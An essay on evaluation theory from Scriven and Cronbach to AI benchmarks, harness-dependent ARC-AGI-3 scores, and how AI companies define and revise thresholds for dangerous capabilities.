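# Evaluating programmes and AI systems: the criteria and standards that make an evaluation credible

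## What evaluation is, and what merit, worth and significance mean

Evaluation is the systematic determination of the merit, worth or significance of something. The thing being evaluated, called the *evaluand*, can be a job-training programme, a school curriculum, a medicine, a regulation, an AI model or a safety measure. People evaluate informally whenever they pick a car or warn a friend off a restaurant. Professional evaluators use stated standards and evidence that other people can check, usually because somebody has to decide whether to renew the funding, buy the product or release the model.

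The definition comes from Michael Scriven, a philosopher who supplied much of the field's vocabulary from the 1960s on. *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (Scriven, 1999) describes evaluation as one discipline with more than twenty branches, which differ in technique but share a logic. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), the German version of a 1967 essay, had already claimed that the procedure is basically the same for a coffee machine, a teaching machine, the plans for a house and a curriculum. If that claim holds, people who evaluate AI systems can learn much more from sixty years of evaluating social programmes than they could if each kind of evaluand needed its own logic.

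### Merit, worth and significance

In *The Nature of Evaluation Part II*, Scriven (1999) equates merit with quality, worth with value, and significance with importance. Suppose a hospital tries out a system that translates English into Finnish accurately and fast. The system has merit because it translates well, whoever uses it. If none of the hospital's patients speak Finnish, it has no worth there. A less accurate system for a language that a fifth of the patients speak has less merit but may be worth a great deal to the hospital. Worth is always worth to someone, and an evaluator who doesn't say to whom has probably measured only merit and left readers to assume the worth.

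Significance is how much the effects matter. Suppose the hospital buys the clumsier system and check-in gets four seconds shorter. With enough patients in the comparison, a statistician would call that difference significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large, but it should not matter to the hospital. If the system also lets surgeons obtain informed consent from patients who previously had no interpreter, that effect is significant in Scriven's sense, even if it concerns thirty people a year. Scriven lists the distinction between these two senses among the things every evaluator has to learn.

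### From a finding to a verdict

An evaluator reaches a verdict in four steps. The first is to choose criteria, the dimensions on which to judge the evaluand. The second is to set standards for each criterion, the levels that count as good, adequate or unacceptable. The evaluator then establishes how the evaluand performs and combines the results into a conclusion. Scriven (2003), in the interview *Ask the Expert*, treats the first two steps as one, identifying the relevant values or standards. They are worth separating because people who agree on a criterion often disagree about the standard.

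In the hospital, one criterion might be the rate of dangerous mistranslations in discharge instructions. The medical director sets the standard at no more than one per thousand sentences. In a test, the system makes four per thousand, so the verdict is that it is not good enough for discharge instructions.

Without a standard, "four dangerous errors per thousand sentences" is only a description. It may be precise and correct, but a reader cannot tell from it whether to use the system. In Scriven's terms, an evaluative conclusion normally needs factual premises, value premises and a step of synthesis that joins them. The value premises can come from sources such as law, professional norms, an assessment of needs or ethics, and philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can establish them objectively.

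Some statements of fact look like evaluations. "She broke the world record for the hundred metres" reports an event and also praises the runner. Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, classes such cases as contextual values, where the audience already holds the standard, so nobody has to state it. A critic can dispute the implied praise without disputing the fact, for instance by pointing out that the track was unusually fast. The same is often true of AI headlines that report a record on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. "A new record on benchmark X" sounds like praise only to a reader who assumes that a high score on X is worth having.

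### Ranking, grading, scoring and apportioning

Evaluative conclusions come in different forms, and evidence that supports one form may not support another. Scriven distinguishes four operations.

Ranking puts evaluands in order. Suppose the hospital tests three translation systems and counts four, nine and fifteen dangerous errors per thousand sentences. The first system ranks highest, but all three fail a standard of one per thousand, and the winner would still send patients home with the wrong dose. A rank shows only how an item compares with the others in the ranking, which is why Scriven warns that the top item in one set may have negligible merit while the bottom item in another may be superb. Reporting the gaps between items helps a little, as when a racing result gives the winning margin in lengths. A buyer who learns that the runner-up was close and much cheaper may sensibly choose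 it.

Grading sorts evaluands into categories such as "excellent", "acceptable" and "unacceptable", whose meanings don't depend on the group being graded. Any number of evaluands can share a grade, and all of them can fail. Scriven rejects grading on a curve, where an instructor fails the bottom tenth of a class regardless of the quality of their work. This ranks students rather than grading them, and some of those who fail may have done acceptable work. Most real decisions need both a ranking and a grade. For example, a hospital choosing among systems needs a ranking to identify the best one and a grade to decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

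Scoring assigns a number on a scale of quality. This works well for sprinters, whose performance can be timed, but badly in university rulebooks that equate 85% with an A, because the same percentage is a greater achievement on a hard test than on an easy one.

Apportioning divides something valuable among evaluands according to their merit. In Scriven's example, a department head has a sum *S* for merit raises. If the scores of all members add up to *M*, a member with score *N* receives *N*/*M* × *S*. With $16,000 to divide and scores of 8, 6 and 2, the raises are $8,000, $6,000 and $2,000. Using this formula means assuming that an 8 is four times as good as a 2, which is a far stronger assumption than ranking requires. Cutting every department's budget by 10% is a worse method, though it looks even fairer, because it rewards whoever padded their budget most.

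### Formative and summative evaluation

American reformers of the period spent millions of dollars on new textbooks and teaching methods, but evaluators compared them with the old ones only after the books were published. By then it was late to discover that many of the students had learned very little, as Johnson and Dick (2012) recount in *Evaluation in Instructional Design*.

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach concluded that evaluators should get involved earlier. In *Evaluation zur Verbesserung von Curricula* (Cronbach, 1972), a translation of his 1963 essay, he argued that evaluation does most good by finding the parts of a course that need revision while its developers are still willing to revise. An evaluator who arrives at the end to certify the product wastes most of his skill. Cronbach also doubted that people learn much from comparing finished courses. The difference between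 two courses' average scores is usually small compared with the differences among classes taking the same course. Patients in a drug trial can be kept from knowing who gets the placebo, but teachers and pupils usually know that they are trying something new, so their enthusiasm may explain a gain that is credited to the course. And when results are combined into a single total score, success on one aim can hide failure on another. He compared the evaluator to an engineer testing a new car, who needs to find out what the car can do and how reliable it is, and who learns little by asking whether it beats a rival make.

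Scriven's 1967 essay was in large part a reply. It separated the *goal* of evaluation, which is always to answer questions about how good something is, from its *roles*, which vary greatly. In its formative role, evaluation helps improve something still under development, and the results stay with the developers. In its summative role, it informs a decision about the finished thing, and the results go to outsiders, such as school officials deciding whether to buy it. Scriven suspected that people stressed the constructive role partly to calm teachers' fear of being judged, and he thought the harm to schools outweighed the benefit of calming them. Showing that an expensive textbook is no better than its competitor saves schools money. His best counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary-school readers from the late 1950s, which only a negative summative evaluation drove out of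 schools. A publisher focused on improving a successful reader might never have examined it for racism.

Robert Stake, another evaluation theorist, illustrated the distinction with a well-known image: when the cook tastes the soup, that is formative, and when the guests taste it, that is summative. The image can mislead. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, stress that Scriven meant two purposes, which the same data can serve, and that he wanted formative evaluation to be just as rigorous, since a wrong finding midway sends the project in the wrong direction. He also wanted it to include an "early-warning summative", a frank overall judgement while there is still time to act on it.

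Cronbach's group at Stanford disagreed about how much rigour evaluation needs, and they have a point. Phillips, who belonged to the group, describes in *The Many Functions of Evaluation in Education* (2018) how the makers of *Sesame Street* ran small, informal studies that took hours or days to settle questions such as how long a skit should last. One unexpected finding was that children learned more when an adult watched with them, so the writers added jokes for adults. A randomised trial would not have been worth the wait for such decisions. Phillips also recalls a delegation from a developing country that had just built a television network for literacy lessons and wanted help with a summative evaluation. Cronbach asked whether the government would close the network if the results were bad. When he learned that this was out of the question, he asked why they should do a summative evaluation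 at all.

The dispute over timing reflected a deeper one about the evaluator's authority. Cronbach held that in a pluralistic democracy an unelected evaluator should not declare a programme good or bad, but should inform all the parties and let the political process settle which values count. Scriven called this shirking. Cronbach's position seems reasonable for a contested school reform, where a political process exists and will debate the report. It is much weaker for a hospital buyer who has a week to decide and cannot set a standard alone.

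### Monitoring, auditing and research

While a programme runs, monitoring tracks how many people enrol, how the money is spent and whether the indicators are moving as planned. It can show that a job-training scheme filled every place, but not whether the training was good or whether the trainees would have found jobs anyway. Scriven regards equating evaluation with monitoring as the primitive stage from which evaluation theory started.

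An audit checks conduct or records against an existing rule. The auditor takes that rule as given, while an evaluator may have to ask whether it is the right one. A training scheme can pass an audit by keeping perfect accounts and following every regulation, even if it benefits nobody.

Research is the field hardest to distinguish from evaluation, because evaluators borrow most of their methods from it. Scriven distinguishes the two by their conclusions. Social scientists stop at the factual result, while evaluators go on to integrate that result with standards. Evaluators must also look for side effects that no hypothesis predicted, since one of them may reverse the verdict. They don't have to explain why something works, though. Scriven points out that doctors evaluated aspirin for fifty years without any idea of how it worked.

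Cronbach and Patrick Suppes instead distinguished research aimed at conclusions from research aimed at decisions, and put evaluation in the second group. Phillips long accepted some such division, citing evaluators' fixed deadlines and tight budgets, but became less committed to it after reading colleagues' evaluations that were also good research. Deadlines and budgets seem a poor way to separate evaluation from research, and it is easier to check whether a study ends in a judgement of value.

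### Two fields with separate histories

Programme evaluation began in schools. In the late nineteenth century Joseph Rice gave a spelling test in a number of American schools and, according to Cronbach, showed that the spelling drill then in fashion was worthless. In the 1930s Ralph Tyler led the Eight-Year Study of progressive education, which became a model as much for its methods as for its findings. Evaluation became a separate specialty in the 1960s and 1970s, as the United States expanded its social and educational programmes and the agencies funding them began to require evaluations. Phillips recalls that many of the reports were shoddy and that even good ones went unused.

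Evaluation methods did not advance steadily. The Coleman report of 1966, a huge statistical study of educational opportunity, turned educators against quantitative evaluation for several decades, according to the economist Larry Orr in the National Academies' workshop record *The Evolution of Federal Evaluation* (2017).

AI evaluation has different origins. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which rival teams worked on the same problem with the same data and measure of success, so that any difference in results had to come from the systems. The same idea led to competitions such as RoboCup, the annual contest for robot footballers, and to benchmarks such as ImageNet (2009), a large collection of labelled pictures, and MMLU (2021), an exam-style test for language models. These tests were designed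 to find which system performed best. For a long time, there was little urgency about the separate question of whether that system was good enough for anyone's purpose.

Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers into six research traditions, each with its own idea of what an evaluation is.

| Tradition | What "evaluation" means there | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Comparing systems by their scores on the same tasks | 72 (57%) |
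| Exploratory | Testing a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | Inferring an underlying ability from a system's answers, as psychologists do with people | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Searching for dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour, often by trying to provoke it | 13 (10%) |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Establishing bounds or guarantees on behaviour, as engineers do for safety-critical software | 10 (7.9%) |
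| Real-world impact | Measuring what changes when people use the system | 4 (3.2%) |

Burden and colleagues picked their sample for variety, and they concede that benchmarking may be over-represented. A few papers are also counted twice in the shares. Even so, the shares are uneven enough to be meaningful. Most of this work scores and ranks systems for what Scriven calls merit. Four papers study people who use the systems, and these bear most directly on worth.

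The survey defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. This is closer to Cronbach's view than to Scriven's. An evaluator can meet this definition without judging the system. The formative and summative roles apply to AI more easily. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, is formative when it produces concrete failures that a developer can train away. If the developer then cites the same exercise as grounds for release, it becomes summative, and the developer is judging its own system. Scriven had advised giving the two roles to different people where possible, because an evaluator who comes to identify with a project loses independence.

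Burden and colleagues also found that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a general-purpose model can do and for identifying the risks it poses. "Capability evaluation" is similarly ambiguous. Developers and regulators use the term for tests that help decide whether a model is safe to release, while companies use it for tests of whether a system can take over some of their work. A high score on the same test might alarm a regulator and please a company, even if both interpreted it correctly.

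## Choosing the criteria and setting the standards

### Fixing the evaluand

Before choosing criteria, an evaluator has to establish exactly what is being evaluated. People often get this wrong with AI systems. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for one test set-up and 99.9% for the other.

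The set-ups differed in the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it each frame of the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it grows too long. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, however much reasoning the testers allowed, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

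OpenAI had encountered the same effect in July, as it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers changed both settings, the score rose to 38.3%.

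ARC Prize treats Astra's two scores as answers to different questions, which seems right. Someone comparing models from several companies needs the Standard score, because every model faced the same conditions. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the other score. The two should not be mixed, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

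A sufficient description of what ARC Prize tested would therefore name the model version, the harness, the reasoning setting and any tools, not just "GPT-6 Astra". Similarly, Scriven (2004), in *Key Evaluation Checklist*, tells evaluators to record the official description of a programme and then write a correct one, which may be very different. Suppose a job-training scheme is advertised as offering twelve weeks of tuition but provides only five. An evaluator who relies on the official description may conclude that twelve weeks of tuition don't help people find work, even though participants received only five.

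### Two lists of criteria

The best-known list of criteria comes from foreign aid. The Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out five criteria in 1991 and added a sixth, coherence, in 2019. OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) pairs each criterion with a question. An evaluator could apply the criteria to an AI programme such as a government agency's new chatbot, which answers benefit claimants' questions and helps them complete their forms.

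| Criterion | The OECD's question | What an evaluator might ask about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the intervention doing the right things? | Is poor information what holds claimants up, or do they mostly suffer from ten-week waits for a decision? |
| Coherence | How well does the intervention fit? | Does the chatbot's advice agree with the agency's letters, its phone line and other agencies' rules? |
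| Effectiveness | Is the intervention achieving its objectives? | Do more claimants submit complete and correct forms, including those who read poorly? |
| Efficiency | How well are resources being used? | What does each extra correct form cost, compared with hiring phone staff or shortening the form? |
| Impact | What difference does the intervention make? | Do fewer families fall into debt, and do people who distrust chatbots stop claiming? |
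| Sustainability | Will the benefits last? | Will the answers stay correct when the law changes or the supplier replaces the model? |

Effectiveness and impact are easy to confuse. The OECD puts the direct results under effectiveness and the broader or longer-term effects, including unintended ones, under impact. It also asks evaluators to look at results for different groups. A chatbot could raise the average quality of claims while claimants with poor English do worse than before, and an evaluator who reports only the average would miss this decline.

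When the OECD consulted evaluators before the 2019 revision, many complained that people applied the criteria mechanically and tried to cover too many questions at once. The revised text therefore tells evaluators to choose criteria according to the purpose of the evaluation. After a three-week pilot of the chatbot, for example, a chapter on whether the benefits last would make little sense, but checking coherence would be reasonable because contradictory advice can do damage on the first day.

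Scriven considers the OECD list primitive. His own Key Evaluation Checklist is longer, with fifteen checkpoints in the 2004 version. The evaluator first describes the programme and its background, and identifies its consumers, the resources available to it and the relevant values. Five partial evaluations follow, on process, outcomes, costs, comparisons and generalizability (whether the programme would work elsewhere and later). The remaining checkpoints cover the overall conclusion, possible recommendations, responsibility for what happened, the report, and an evaluation of the evaluation itself. Scriven expects people to go through the list many times. For example, an evaluator who discovers an unexpected side effect under "outcomes" has to go back and decide which value bears on it.

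In practice, Scriven's list improves on the OECD's mainly by giving comparison its own checkpoint. The OECD mentions feasible alternatives only when explaining efficiency, where a busy evaluator can easily skip them. Scriven tells the evaluator to look for a much cheaper alternative that works nearly as well and a more expensive one that works much better. For the chatbot, the cheaper alternative might be rewriting the two questions on the form that confuse most people, and the more expensive one might be a human adviser for every claimant. His cost checkpoint also includes time and stress, so an hour that a claimant spends arguing with the chatbot counts even though the agency doesn't pay for it.

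The evaluator still has to turn the entries in either list, such as "outcomes" or "effectiveness", into criteria for the particular evaluand. *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (Scriven, 2000) requires these criteria to be complete, since something can do well on every item of an incomplete list and still be terrible. If the evaluator is going to add up scores, the criteria must also not overlap. A list that contains both "ease of use" and "claimant satisfaction" probably counts the same thing twice.

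### Should a programme be judged by its own goals?

The OECD defines effectiveness by the programme's objectives, but Scriven thinks objectives are a bad place to start. For decades, social-science textbooks taught evaluators to identify a programme's goals, translate them into measurable behaviour, test the participants and declare success if they met the goals. By contrast, people buying a washing machine want to know whether it meets their needs, whatever the manufacturer intended.

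Suppose the benefits agency's stated goal is to cut phone calls by 20%. If calls fall by 25%, the target may have been too low, while a 15% fall would count as failing even though the chatbot may have helped thousands of people at little cost. The goal may also be irrelevant to what claimants need, or even work against it, since the agency could reduce calls by making people give up. A fall in calls also doesn't show side effects, such as claimants following wrong advice and later having to repay money. Even when a worthwhile goal is fully met, the chatbot can be a poor choice if another method would have met the goal at lower cost.

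Scriven's alternative is *goal-free evaluation*. The evaluator avoids learning the official goals, looks for everything the programme did, and compares those effects with the needs of the people affected. Not knowing the goals is meant to keep the evaluator's attention broad. For example, an evaluator who hasn't read about the 20% target may start by talking to claimants rather than checking the phone logs, and so learn that some stopped phoning because they stopped claiming.

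The obvious objection to goal-free evaluation is that whoever pays for a programme is entitled to know whether it did what they paid for. A legislature that votes money to reduce errors in benefit claims needs to know whether errors fell, not just that the programme had many interesting effects. The OECD gives accountability, including information for the public, as one of the two uses of its criteria, alongside learning. Announcing a goal in advance also prevents an agency from searching through forty outcomes afterwards and presenting the best-looking one as the programme's purpose, an advantage that Scriven underrates. A goal-free evaluator has more freedom to choose among outcomes in this way, and also decides what the claimants need. Cronbach's worry about unelected evaluators therefore applies more strongly to this method than to the textbook one.

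Scriven partly concedes the point, since his checklist includes organisational goals among the possible sources of value and "goals met" among the things a client may want to hear about. The remaining dispute is whether to look at goals or effects first. The sensible compromise is to search for effects before reading the goals, then read them and report whether the programme met them. The reverse order doesn't work, because an evaluator who has read the goals can't forget them.

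### Can facts support a value judgement?

Many twentieth-century social scientists would have rejected this exercise as unscientific. Their argument, which draws on the philosopher David Hume, has two premises. The first is that value judgements never follow from facts alone. For example, we can't deduce whether the agency ought to use the chatbot just from the fact that it gives wrong advice in 3% of conversations. The second is that science consists only of factual claims. If both are true, science can't support a verdict on the chatbot, and an evaluator who gives one is only expressing an opinion.

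Scriven disputes both premises. He answers the first with an example from the philosopher John Searle. Jones's promise to repay Smith is an observable fact, and it follows that Jones ought to repay him, because creating an obligation is part of what promising means. He answers the second by pointing out that scientists routinely make value judgements, such as calling an instrument unreliable or an experiment badly designed, and that without such judgements nobody could distinguish astronomy from astrology.

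Scriven also replies to G. E. Moore, who argued in the early twentieth century that no list of natural properties could define "good". He agrees that no single list will do, because the list differs for every kind of thing. People learn that a good apple has no worms or bruises, and specialists learn what equipment a good clinic needs. "Good" refers to whichever properties matter for the thing in question, so an evaluator can look for those properties without a general definition of goodness.

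Scriven's promise argument looks weaker than he makes out. Under the rules of duelling, a man who accepted a challenge was obliged to turn up and fire, but it doesn't follow that he really ought to have fired. Similarly, a critic can grant that Jones has an obligation under the rules of promising and still ask why anyone should follow those rules. Most people have a good answer, but it contains a value premise.

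The argument from science is better, but it proves less than an evaluator needs. Astronomers agree about what makes data bad because they share the aim of describing the sky accurately, whereas claimants, taxpayers and ministers don't share a single aim for a benefits system. Experts on benefits could agree on every fact and still disagree about how many fraudulent payments to accept in order to avoid one wrongful refusal. The appeal to good apples has the same limit, because it works only where people already agree on what the thing being judged is for.

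Evaluators can accept Hume's argument and still reach verdicts. In the hospital example, the medical director's standard supplied the value premise that the argument requires. The value-free doctrine wrongly assumes that such premises must be private tastes that nobody can argue about. People can check whether a standard is consistent with the law, whether it reflects what patients need and whether its author would accept it in a similar case. They may still disagree, so evaluators should state their value premises openly.

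### Whose values?

Scriven's checklist contains sixteen possible sources of value, from the needs of the people affected to cultural tradition, and they often conflict. In a benefits programme that uses a chatbot, for example, claimants need prompt payment, the finance ministry wants fewer overpayments, and staff don't want to spend their time apologising for the chatbot's mistakes.

Scriven puts consumers first, and counts as consumers both the people who use a service and those it affects indirectly, such as their families. He argues that evaluators have weaker obligations to the programme's staff, because the programme doesn't exist for the staff's benefit. He treats funders and taxpayers separately from both groups. The OECD moved a little in this direction in 2019, when it added beneficiaries' priorities to its definition of relevance so that donors and governments would not be the only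 ones deciding what is urgent.

Consumers don't always want what they need. A claimant whose claim will fail needs to be told so, but may want to hear that it will succeed. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for an assessment of needs, though an evaluator needs strong evidence to put people's needs ahead of their wishes. Legal requirements are easier to apply. If the chatbot unlawfully discloses claimants' medical records, it should fail however much time it saves them. But the law leaves out much of what makes advice good or bad, so compliance can't be the only criterion.

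Putting users first doesn't work for AI systems that can harm people who don't use them. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network may be delighted with it, but the patients whose operations the hospital cancels never chose the model and may never learn that it played a part. Scriven's checklist includes effects on people whom a programme didn't target, but a company that asks only its customers what they value will never hear from those people. For dangerous capabilities, the people at risk have the best claim to supply the value premises, but they are also the hardest to consult, so in practice governments, outside experts or the companies themselves speak for them.

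### Outputs and outcomes

Even evaluators who agree on what matters often judge a programme by something easier to count. *Outputs* are what a programme or tool directly produces, such as conversations with claimants. *Outcomes* are the changes that result for people, such as receiving the right payment. Scriven treats most outputs as part of the process that leads to the real results.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much the measured effect of AI coding tools can depend on the criterion. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone. Among developers who had adopted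 all three, the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes to the code, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, which are packaged versions of software, rose by only 30%. The effect on commits was therefore six times as large as the effect on releases.

The pattern is even stronger for agents that work alongside the programmer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human steps between writing code and releasing it, since somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide to publish it. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

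A release is still an output, because nobody has to use it. Demirer and colleagues measured use separately, with totals for four app marketplaces rather than data on the same developers. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data. The study also measured use crudely, by counting ratings or downloads, and left out software that companies write for themselves. The flat figures are therefore only weak evidence that AI coding tools bring users no benefit, but much stronger evidence against using commits to measure that benefit.

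For the chatbot, the chain might run from conversations to completed forms, then to correct payments, then to fewer families in debt. The later steps matter more but take longer to observe, and more things besides the chatbot influence them. An evaluator should measure as far along the chain as possible in the time before the decision. If they have to stop at completed forms, they should give a reason to believe that completed forms lead to correct payments.

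### How to set a standard

If the criterion is the share of payments that are correct, someone still has to decide what share is good enough. The easiest source for that number is the law. Scriven's example is a safety rule that requires a fire extinguisher within five feet of each machine operator, which any inspector can check with a tape measure. Legal minimums carry authority and leave little room for dispute, but they are usually low, and there may be none for new technology.

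Another option is to compare the evaluand with people. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity on that measure. But the median excludes players who failed the level, so the baseline describes successful players rather than typical ones. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the benchmark's public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% looks much better against that estimate than against a perfect score. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the lower figure, but everyone who sets a human baseline has to choose which humans to use. The chatbot might do better than a claimant struggling alone with the form, but not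 better than a new recruit at the call centre or an adviser with twenty years' experience.

Current practice is a third source of standards. Scriven illustrates its effect with wristwatches. To catch trains and arrive at meetings on time, people need a watch that gains or loses no more than about a minute a month. When he was writing, many ordinary movements already did far better, so he suggested that a good watch by modern standards should drift by no more than a minute a year. The standard based on practice is twelve times as strict as the one based on need, and a buyer who only wants to catch trains can ignore it.

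Standards for dangerous AI capabilities are mostly based on risk. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who build safety tests at the company Pattern Labs, describes two ways to set them. One is to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The other is to ask whether a model exceeds what attackers can already do, which is a version of judging by current practice. When a product such as a watch is compared with others on the market, the standard gets stricter as the products improve. But a safety standard based on what attackers can do gets looser as their tools improve, because a new model has to exceed a more dangerous baseline before it fails. Each model in a long series could add a little to what attackers can do and still pass, while the total risk keeps growing.

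Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which a government wants to know whether an AI system would help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. Because these attackers are insiders, the relevant skill is moving from one computer to another inside the network, rather than scouting a target from outside. They suggest setting the threshold at malicious code that can do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software, which is specific enough for others to dispute.

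They also give three tests for a threshold. Evaluators must be able to measure it fairly easily. There must be reason to think that a model that crosses it makes the feared harm more likely. And experts who look at the same results should agree on whether the model crossed it. They insist that people settle disagreements about the threshold while designing the evaluation, because a dispute that begins once the results are in is much more damaging. These practitioners note that nobody has yet validated their recommendations by experiment, but the tests are a fair way to examine the thresholds that AI companies use.

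### The companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. Two of these capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a web summary of the policy, defines the first, CB-1, as the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. The definition covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

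This wording specifies who must be helped but leaves vague how much help counts as significant. If students with access to the model completed 30% more steps of a laboratory procedure than students without it, one expert could call that significant help and another could say that the students remain far from a weapon. The definition wouldn't settle the disagreement. The same summary lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview and mentions that the model can save even experts substantial time. Saving experts time would not by itself be enough to meet the definition, because a novice may be unable to use information that saves an expert a month.

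The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording. The earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model meets the threshold only if it could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas considers the new definition more specific, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new definition is probably easier to apply, but it also looks harder to meet, because a model could save a competent team a year of work without being able to replace the best scientist in the field. If so, some models could meet the old threshold but not the new one, and the change is more than a clarification.

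OpenAI uses levels called High and Critical. It defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that can either develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems, using flaws their makers don't yet know about, or "meaningfully assist" complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The first ability is fairly easy to test because an attack either works or doesn't, although someone has to decide which systems count as well defended. "Meaningfully assist" has the same weakness as Anthropic's "significantly help".

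OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different requirements for the two levels. The company doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. If OpenAI mistakenly rates a Critical model as High, the model can therefore go without those safeguards during training.

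In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Later that month, it described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company that waited for proof could have left the model at High on the same evidence. The definition of a level doesn't cover unclear results, so a usable standard has to include a rule for them. Where the harm would be severe, treating the level as crossed until it can be ruled out seems the better rule, even though this will sometimes hold up a harmless model.

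The companies write all of these standards themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's risk assessment draws on feedback from academics, industry bodies, the American government and the European Commission "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is. The medical director who set the standard in the hospital example had no stake in selling the translation system, whereas these developers have products to sell.

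The companies can also rewrite the standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels. Anthropic has since replaced it with a third version, whose threshold for automated AI research it reworded in April 2026 after readers found the language unclear. OpenAI has also revised its framework, including its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

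Some of these changes are improvements, and companies should be free to make vague thresholds more precise. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it can turn a fail into a pass without making anything safer. ARC Prize dealt with a similar problem by publishing the scores from both harnesses, clearly labelled. A developer that changes a threshold could likewise publish its next verdict under both the old and new wording, so that readers can see whether the change affected the verdict.

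## Measuring performance on a criterion

After choosing a criterion and a standard, an evaluator has to measure how the evaluand performs. The evaluator can time the replies of the benefits agency's chatbot with a stopwatch. The quality of its advice is harder to measure, because the evaluator has to infer it from something observable, such as the chatbot's answers to test questions. Psychologists call a quality like this a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the quality its makers say it measures.

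A thermometer maker can compare a new thermometer with a trusted one, but psychologists in the 1950s had no trusted measure of anxiety with which to compare a new questionnaire. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach, who later turned to evaluating courses, and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect check. The tester predicts what else should be true if the questionnaire measures anxiety, and then tests those predictions. For instance, scores should probably rise before an operation and fall afterwards. A failed prediction counts against the questionnaire, although the tester's theory of anxiety may be wrong instead.

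### From a quality to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating AI systems poses the same kind of problem as measuring democracy or ideology in the social sciences. They recommend a four-level framework from political science. For the chatbot, the evaluator starts with the *background concept*, everything that people have in mind when they talk about good advice. They narrow it down to an explicit definition, the *systematized concept*, which might be advice that is legally correct, mentions every relevant deadline and makes sense to a claimant with no legal training. The *measurement instruments* put this definition into practice. In this case they are the test questions, the marking guide and the formula for combining the marks. Applying them to the chatbot's answers produces the *measurements*.

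According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Whoever writes the questions then decides what good advice is, perhaps without noticing. If the definition is written down, outsiders can object to it. A claimants' charity may be unable to read the scoring code, but it can point out that the definition doesn't cover whether the chatbot tells people about other benefits they could claim. Wallach and colleagues' own example is a test for text that demeans social groups. Disabled people might object that its list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational".

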